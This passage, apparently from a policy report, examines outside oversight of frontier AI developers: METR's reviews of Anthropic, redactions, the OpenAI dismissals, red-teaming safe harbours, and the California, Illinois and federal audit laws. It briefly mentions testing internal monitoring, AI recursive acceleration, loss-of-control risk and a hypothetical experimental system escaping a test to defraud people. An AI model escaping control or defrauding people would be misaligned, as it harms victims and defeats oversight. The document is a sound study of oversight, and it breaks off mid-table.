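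METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the claim, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field.

METR published two versions of the review on 8 May. One assessed Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other assumed that the report would be corrected, as METR expected, to explain the missing answer and include the omitted word "modest". METR advises readers to use the first. Neither correction addresses the main criticisms, which are that the survey had only 16 respondents and did not offer them a lower answer option. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and finer answer choices, along with measurements that would give earlier warning.

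Anthropic deserves credit for letting the review appear, because it had the power to block it. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the danger and disagreed only about the proof, so publication did Anthropic little harm beyond some embarrassment. The review also came late. METR began work on 6 March and published two months later. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report nor the review applied to it.

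### November 2026: twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

In May METR had accused Anthropic of missing the possibility that AI was already speeding up AI research. By the autumn METR was studying that possibility itself, this time with what Anthropic calls employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

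METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny, the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

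METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep its confidential information from speeding up rival developers' work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

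Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If AI research is moving dangerously fast, publishing how one company sped it up could increase the danger, and developers with weaker safeguards might be among those who learn the most from it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text the safety concern would justify withholding.

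METR also reviewed Anthropic's public claim, made three months earlier in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

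The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' findings as showing that the models had crossed it.

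On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic filed an amended S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) saying that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, but Anthropic gave different grounds for its decision. It cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models.

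### Who controlled the text

Anthropic had some control over METR's text in each of the three reviews, and the terms changed as the work became more sensitive.

| Review | What Anthropic could do to METR's text | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement; it made no changes | Its opinion of the redactions in Anthropic's own report |
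| May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review; it did neither | That a review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| November 2026 | Redact any non-public information; it redacted most of the key evidence | That Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended on it |

METR had some protection in May because it had the right to say that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, METR could not have published its criticisms, but people would have noticed that a promised review never appeared.

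Companies had more freedom to withdraw from another METR project, a pilot risk assessment run with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the terms. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each company could decide which non-public facts about itself METR could use, and until it approved those facts, it could withdraw silently for any reason.

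Letting companies withdraw from an assessment without public notice can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join, and two of the three that would have had alarming results leave. Readers would see an alarming result for one company in eight, when the true figure is three in ten. Four companies appeared in METR's pilot, and under its terms readers would not know if a fifth had joined and left.

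The report states that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and calls this a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It says this dependence affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

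The missing comparisons matter to outsiders because, where safety depends on the least careful company, the public most needs to know which company that is. The developers listed as having run pilots with METR are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. xAI, which came near the bottom of the transparency index described earlier, is not on the list. The list doesn't show whether METR ever asked xAI, but xAI's absence fits the prediction that voluntary schemes tend to miss the companies with the most to hide.

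### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged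 people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information that the company's rules protect, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly when the conversation is unwelcome. Neither account establishes what the researchers told METR or which rule the disclosure broke.

Whoever is right, employees at other companies may conclude that a careless sentence to a reviewer could get them fired. If they do, fewer will volunteer for interviews, and those who volunteer will say less. In the 2025 pilot, interviews with staff who volunteered were METR's only independent check on Anthropic's answers. SB 53 would not reassure employees much, because its whistleblower protections do not cover reports to an outside evaluator.

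OpenAI's relationship with METR survived. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### What a reader can check

Readers can check much of the May review themselves. They can see that 16 people are a small sample and that "below 50 per cent" is not the same as "very low". The argument against the survey doesn't depend on the confidential material METR had, so readers can follow it without trusting either METR or Anthropic.

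Readers can scrutinize much less of the November assessment in that way. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make that hard to argue, but only Anthropic has those models. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers cannot test METR's conclusion on one of the most important questions in the assessment.

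They have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain how to combine it. Another competent team might have estimated 1.4 or 2.5 from the same evidence. Public accounts quickly drop this uncertainty. In its summary line, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) states only that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

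The assessment still has considerable value. METR had no fee at stake, and Anthropic let it publish a finding that contradicted the impression the company had given in August, which a reviewer who wanted only to please the company would not have written. METR's statement about the redactions is also useful, because readers learn from it that the public evidence is incomplete and should not be judged as the whole case. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the assessment, and he suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

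Readers cannot confirm that the company showed METR everything relevant, and perhaps the reviewers cannot either. Employee-like access does not rule out a serious omission, but it makes one harder, since people who spend weeks inside a company can notice when a document refers to another they have not seen.

### Proposals for more informative reviews

In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled standards. No comparable method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make precise, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. She thinks the evidence itself has to be public so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards, which a private verdict from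 a trusted expert does not help them do.

Her argument applies to the November assessment. Anthropic chose the threshold, and METR had to use evidence that other researchers cannot see to judge whether the company had reached it. Because of the redactions, researchers who disagree with METR about how to measure acceleration will not be able to show why.

METR's proposals for informing the public, including *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*, focus on the risk that people will lose control of AI. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. These assessments would not have to wait for a product launch and would cover models that a company never releases. METR also wants clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and the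 public, which would leave less to private negotiation. It has separately outlined how outsiders could investigate after an AI agent misbehaves, including what questions they should answer, what access they would need, and how they should share their findings.

METR cannot impose any of this, but legislatures could, and Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual audits from 2028.

A more modest reform would standardise what reviewers say about their own work. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with a short structured statement of who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important details such as the auditors' conflicts of interest or their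 level of access to the model.

METR's reviews would do fairly well on such a card because they already describe the access, the terms of publication and the number of interviews. The card would not recover any redacted evidence. It would be more useful for comparing METR with a reviewer who spent two days with a public model and wrote an accurate but uninformative report of finding no serious problems.

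### Legal protection for researchers without an invitation

Most researchers never receive an invitation like METR's. They test AI models through ordinary accounts, and the terms of service often forbid what they need to do, such as trying to make a model give dangerous instructions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues report that some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they do this work or publish it. (Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

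They ask developers for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect the same research from account suspensions. For example, developers could let universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, and could give anyone they suspend a fair appeal. The legal safe harbour is worth much less without the technical one, because a company can stop an inconvenient study by closing an account, without going to court.

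Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbour. Vetting by an outside body would partly address this risk, as would requiring researchers to report what they find and keep dangerous details private. A company would still not have to tolerate someone who extracted instructions for a weapon and then used or sold them.

American law already protects some of this work. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people doing good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy covers research on security flaws, so it may not protect a study of whether a chatbot gives racially biased advice. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks to study bias and other harmful output in AI models. The Copyright Office recommended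 against it, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the ban.

Longpre and a larger group went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposing a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes with safe harbours at every major provider, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same attack often works on several companies' models, and a researcher who reports it to one developer has not warned the others.

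These protections would let many more people examine the models the public uses, without asking the developer's permission or submitting a draft for approval. They would not have produced METR's November findings, which depended on unreleased models, training records and conversations with staff. They also would not protect an employee who talks to an outside reviewer. That protection would require a change to whistleblower law, such as adding approved evaluators to the list of people to whom staff at a frontier developer may safely report a danger.

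## Licensed private verifiers: from regulatory markets to California's SB 813

METR can review Anthropic's safety claims only because Anthropic allows it. A government could make outside oversight compulsory by licensing several private specialists and requiring every AI company to hire one. Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed this arrangement, which they call a regulatory market, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The idea has since influenced several American bills, including SB 813, which California enacted in September 2026. The enacted law does not require AI companies to do anything, and it offers little to those that volunteer.

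### How a regulatory market would work

The government would first set outcomes, without telling anyone how to achieve them. For driverless cars, one of Clark and Hadfield's examples, it might set a maximum accident rate, and it could also set broader principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.

Private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, would work out the methods. One might demand access to the cars' data and use machine learning to find driving behaviour that tends to lead to accidents. It could then order the taxi company to assess the risk, or even build a tool for changing the cars' software directly. Before selling this service, the private regulator would have to get a government licence by showing that its method achieved the outcomes.

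Every taxi company would then have to sign a contract with a licensed regulator, but it could choose which one and switch later. The contract, together with the government's authorisation, would let the regulator impose requirements and collect fines.

The government would keep checking the results, perhaps by comparing accident rates among the clients of different regulators. It could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many accidents. For other technologies, it could run its own tests, such as trying to hack the software of drones that a private regulator oversees.

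This design is meant to make licensed regulators compete only on cost and efficiency. All of them must achieve the same public goal, so a regulator could win clients by finding a cheaper way to keep accidents below the limit, but not by tolerating more accidents.

### Two deficits

Supporters of regulatory markets argue that existing ways of regulating AI suffer from either a technical deficit or a democratic one.

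The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a general aim, such as "safe", into technical requirements for a product that changes every few months. They also have far less money than the industry. Clark and Hadfield note that the US National Science Foundation, a major public funder of computer science, spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development. A regulatory market would attract private money and engineers to the problem. A safety team inside an AI company might leave to set up a private regulator.

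The democratic deficit arises when governments, lacking expertise, let industry set the standards. Many of these standards depend on value judgments, such as how much risk the public should bear, and voters have no say over a company's choices. For example, the European Union gave people a right to have some outdated search results removed, but left search engines to decide each request. By 2016 Google estimated that its internal panels were considering almost 600 requests a day. In a regulatory market, elected governments would define the right and an independent regulator would set the procedure.

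SB 53 has some of the same weakness, because developers design their own precautions and no public body decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

### Rare disasters and a small market

A regulatory market can keep private verifiers from competing on leniency only if the government can measure the outcome it cares about. Measurement is feasible for car accidents, which are frequent, but much harder for catastrophes.

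Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lax one has a 90 per cent chance. The government will most likely see two clean records, although one regulator's clients are ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe in any year. If the lax regulator is also cheaper, AI companies will choose it. In Hart and colleagues' terms, the regulator's thoroughness is a noncontractible quality. The government could inspect the regulators' methods instead of waiting for a disaster, but it would then need much of the expertise it had hoped to buy from the market.

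Another difficulty is that there may be too few companies to regulate. Clark and Hadfield warn that if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, they cannot support a competitive market of regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and some fear of losing them. They also hope that a government could supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. That would greatly reduce the government's work in overseeing businesses that build products on AI models, but there are so few frontier developers that it might have about as many regulators to supervise as developers.

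The private regulators would also depend on the companies they police for their income. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that the regulators might help clients cheat, and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Their main safeguard is the government's power to revoke licences. They also expect regulators to report rivals that cheat, since those rivals would be taking their clients. They are more hopeful about private certifiers of medical devices and the approved regulators of legal services in the United Kingdom.

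### Dean Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) drew heavily on the regulatory market but made it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, and a frontier developer could choose to seek certification from one of them. The certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year.

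In return, the developer would gain protection from tort liability, or legal responsibility for injuries and losses, when a customer misused its model. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud a pensioner, for example, the pensioner could sue the criminal but, in most cases, not the developer.

A developer would lose the protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an experimental system that escaped from a test and began defrauding people. It also would not affect other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights.

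In Ball's version, the private certifiers write the safety standards. The government commission mainly checks that the certifiers are competent and independent, and has no broad power to make rules. Ball suggests that once lawmakers have better data, they could set targets, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents. His proposal therefore keeps the regulatory market's remedy for the technical deficit but postpones most of its remedy for the democratic deficit.

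Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He thinks holding developers liable for every misuse of a technology as general as intelligence would expose them to almost unlimited claims, and that judges and juries without expertise would end up writing the first safety standards.

The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer can do much more than a phone company to prevent misuse. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. He would presumably answer that certification is a better way than lawsuits to make developers do it.

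### Would developers choose the most lenient certifier?

Developers that want legal protection as cheaply as possible have a reason to pick the least demanding certifier. Ball anticipates this problem and points out that if the government revoked a certifier's licence, all of its clients would lose their protection, including those that had caused no harm. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for being lax.

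How well this works depends on how likely the government is to act. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year in testing and delays, and losing the protection would cost the developer $500 million. The threat outweighs the saving only if the developer thinks the certifier has more than a 4 per cent chance of losing its licence each year.

A government may well hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that most of the industry uses, because doing so would expose almost every developer to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and expects the government to use it only for serious misconduct. A somewhat careless certifier might therefore never lose its licence.

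### What would victims lose?

The pensioner in the earlier example might recover nothing, since criminals are often hard to find and may have spent the money. Without the protection, the pensioner could at least argue that the developer had been careless.

Ball's main reply is that the courts compensate victims badly. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, and only about half of the money that defendants pay reaches the victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. He cites an estimate that victims receive 85 per cent of the money under a federal programme for people injured by vaccines. He also argues that preventing harm through audits is better than paying for it afterwards, and suggests that lawmakers could weaken or remove the protection for the largest disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million in property damage.

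These criticisms of the courts are reasonable, but outsiders are still better off with half of a payment than with none, and Ball's outline does not include a compensation fund like the one for vaccines. The protection also removes a financial reason for developers to protect outsiders. Good audits may make up for this, but if the certifier is lax, the developer takes fewer precautions and outsiders cannot sue it for ordinary negligence.

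### Would the most dangerous developers volunteer?

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Anton Leicht, who broadly supports private governance, doubts that legal protection would attract developers when it mattered most. A company that believed it was about to release a world-changing system might not worry about lawsuits, he argues, and so might not seek certification. The government would then need its own experts, but it might have let their skills decline while private bodies did the routine work.

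Leicht also objects that the plan depends on liability law continuing to frighten developers. If lawmakers made the law fairer and more predictable, developers would have less reason to seek certification. Leicht reports Ball's reply that he "rejects the casino" of unpredictable lawsuits, but developers who did not join the plan would still face them.

An article in The Dispatch makes the related criticism that private governance mostly acts after deployment and gives nobody the power to stop a reckless company beforehand. This somewhat understates the value of the annual audits, which could find a problem before it hurt anyone. But the most a certifier can do in Ball's version is withdraw the legal protection, and a company willing to risk lawsuits could release its model anyway.

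### How SB 813 changed

In early 2025 SB 813 was a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By 26 March it had become a bill about AI. Its author was Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, and its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI. (In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes or backs it.)

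Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that he helped come up with the idea Fathom was promoting to legislators. Hadfield also supported the effort, appearing with Fathom's Andrew Freedman on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, to present SB 813 as a form of regulatory market.

The first AI version offered developers more protection than Ball had suggested. It let the attorney general designate private certifiers and made certification an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, which meant a developer could win even if the rest of the victim's case was sound. The defence covered harm from a certified model generally, not only from misuse by customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a developer would lose it only if the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. The Senate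 Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the protection as "civil immunity".

A version dated 1 May replaced this defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, as the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. A court would start by assuming that the developer had been careful, but a victim could still win with evidence to the contrary. This protected developers much less than the earlier defence, because people who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway.

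The bill then stalled in committee until January 2026, when it emerged without protection from liability. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version that instead created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

Under a more ambitious plan in June, the commission would write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the advanced standards would have to consider whether a system's risk was appropriate in light of the "affected populations", which would include outsiders. Developers could still ignore the scheme, but this was the closest California came to the original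 theory, because a public body would have decided what counted as safe.

Business groups objected. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also said it was unclear whether the standards would be advisory or, in practice, binding. TechNet, a trade association, warned that developers would face conflicting standards in different states.

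Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards from SB 813 before the final votes on 30 August. The Assembly passed what remained by 67 votes to 6, and nobody in the Senate voted against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September, although some commentators had written in August that the bill had failed.

### What the signed law does

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet, and when it will suspend or remove them. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

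The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods, whether it has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

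An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. However, the company still chooses its IVO and can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the result.

Every IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods, and describe changes to its governance or funding that are relevant to its independence. The IVO may redact the report on much the same terms that SB 53 sets for developers.

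The report covers the verifier, not the AI systems it has examined. An IVO could find serious faults in five models and meet every reporting duty without naming any of them. An earlier version of the bill would have required the IVO to discuss whether existing safeguards were adequate for the risks it had observed, which would have given the legislature much more information about AI safety.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

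If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can use the audit as evidence of care, but a jury can still decide that the developer was not careful enough. Courts generally treat compliance with industry customs similarly, so the clause may not change much. It is still far better for victims than the original defence, which could have ended their case.

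A voluntary audit could even increase a developer's legal risk. If the auditor finds a fault and the developer does not fix it, a victim may later use the report to show that the developer knew about it. Ball's protection would have reduced this risk. Without it, a company's lawyers may advise against having an audit.

### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It applies to audits of whether a company has the internal controls or processes it needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to see the register and report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

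A registered auditor must be independent of its client and may not evaluate its own work. It may not assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible position in the same area at the client within the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law has no such waiting period, so they can apply as soon as the work is finished. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead.

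AB 1405 also requires a fairly informative audit report. The auditor must describe the scope, the results, any faults and suitable remedies, and must disclose important gaps in its evidence or access. This resembles the proposal for audit cards, except that the report goes to the company. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires anyone to publish it, so a company could publicize only good results. The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for ten years, which might help a court or investigator later.

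The agency estimated that running the 2025 version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may cover the reasonable cost of running the final scheme, and auditors will presumably pass the fees on to the companies that hire them.

Auditors who check compliance must register in California, but registration mostly requires them to supply information and follow rules of conduct. Designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) involves a real test of expertise but is optional. California has therefore begun to license the people who inspect AI services without requiring the services to be inspected.

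### Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio

Other states have also taken up private verification. Ohio's HB 628 would give certified companies a presumption of reasonable care, much like the May 2025 version of SB 813. Connecticut's SB 5 provides for a pilot programme, and Virginia has chosen to study the idea.

Ohio's proposal would give companies the clearest reason to take part, but people who sue a certified company would bear some of the cost if the verifier had been careless. Connecticut's pilot could produce evidence that nobody has yet, such as which companies volunteer, what verifiers charge and how many serious faults they find. A study like Virginia's would not provide that evidence, but it is cheaper and commits the state to nothing.

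TechNet cited the Ohio and Connecticut measures as evidence that developers would face incompatible rules. That risk is small while participation is voluntary, because developers can ignore standards they dislike. It would grow if several states attached legal benefits or duties to certification by different verifiers.

### How much of the theory survived

California kept the idea of private verifiers that the government approves and can remove, but left out most of the features meant to make them effective.

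| Question | Clark and Hadfield | Ball | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies use a verifier? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides what counts as safe? | Government sets the outcomes | Private certifiers write the standards | Working groups help identify standards, but the state sets no required level of safety |
| What does a company gain? | It complies with the law | Protection from most claims over customers' misuse | Evidence for use in court, and perhaps a better reputation |
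| What happens to a lax verifier? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence, and its clients lose their protection | It can lose its designation |

The last row omits an important difference in the grounds for removal. In the original theory, a private regulator can lose its licence because its clients have too many accidents. The grounds listed in SB 813 all concern the verifier's own conduct, such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. An honest and well-organised IVO whose methods did not reduce harm might keep its designation indefinitely, unless the agency judged it incompetent.

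Demand for verifiers is also uncertain. Some companies may pay for an assessment to reassure their customers, and Freedman told Axios that certifying bodies for AI safety would emerge in any case. But like other voluntary schemes, this one is likely to miss the least careful developers.

New York City's experience suggests that legal duties are better at creating a market. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyzes an early version of the bill, attributes the existence of many AI auditing firms largely to the city's law on automated hiring tools. That law gave auditors a reason to set up in business, even though the search of employers' websites found few published audits.

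The strongest argument for SB 813 is that it may later make it easier to pass a law requiring audits. California legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to require audits of AI systems. An early draft of SB 53, for example, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Business groups had argued that AI auditing lacked settled standards, sufficient resources and proper rules for auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the lack of a framework for auditors was a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest in auditing.

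Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the new laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Illinois has already made audits compulsory from 2028, before California has decided who is qualified to carry them out.

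## Compulsory audits: the Illinois law and the federal FRONTIER Act

From January 2028, Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year. No other American state does this. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require similar audits nationally and would also place a licensed verifier inside the very largest companies.

An audit of an AI developer can check whether the developer kept its own promises, such as a promise to test every model before release, and whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept. A company that promises very little can easily pass the first check and fail the second. Illinois auditors will look mainly at promises, while the FRONTIER Act covers both.

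### What Illinois auditors will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. Like the main duties in California's SB 53, it applies to companies with a frontier model and over $500 million in annual revenue. It also copies most of California's disclosure duties.

The auditor must check whether the company has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements about risk. As in California, the law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, so the audit mostly checks whether the company has followed its own framework.

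The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. The auditors must disclose their names, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. There is no deadline for finishing it.

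The auditor and the AI company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. But Illinois does not license auditors, and it expects them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for AI safety. For this reason, Cotra called talk of auditing AI companies premature.

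Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The state gets the redacted report

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and make no copies.

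Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company decides what to redact and describes its reasons, under terms much like California's. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law entitles them only to the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. Suppose the auditor finds that a company skipped testing whether its AI could help with biological weapons. The company could not legally claim a clean result, because the law forbids misleading statements about compliance. But it might remove the details on public safety grounds, and the attorney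 general would have to judge the redaction from the company's own description of it.

The attorney general could probably obtain the full report during an investigation or lawsuit. Legislators seem to have expected the state to hold some full reports, since they exempted those reports from public records requests. But the attorney general needs a reason to open an investigation, and the redactions may hide it.

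### The federal bill and its three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

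In December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. It had gone to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

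The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
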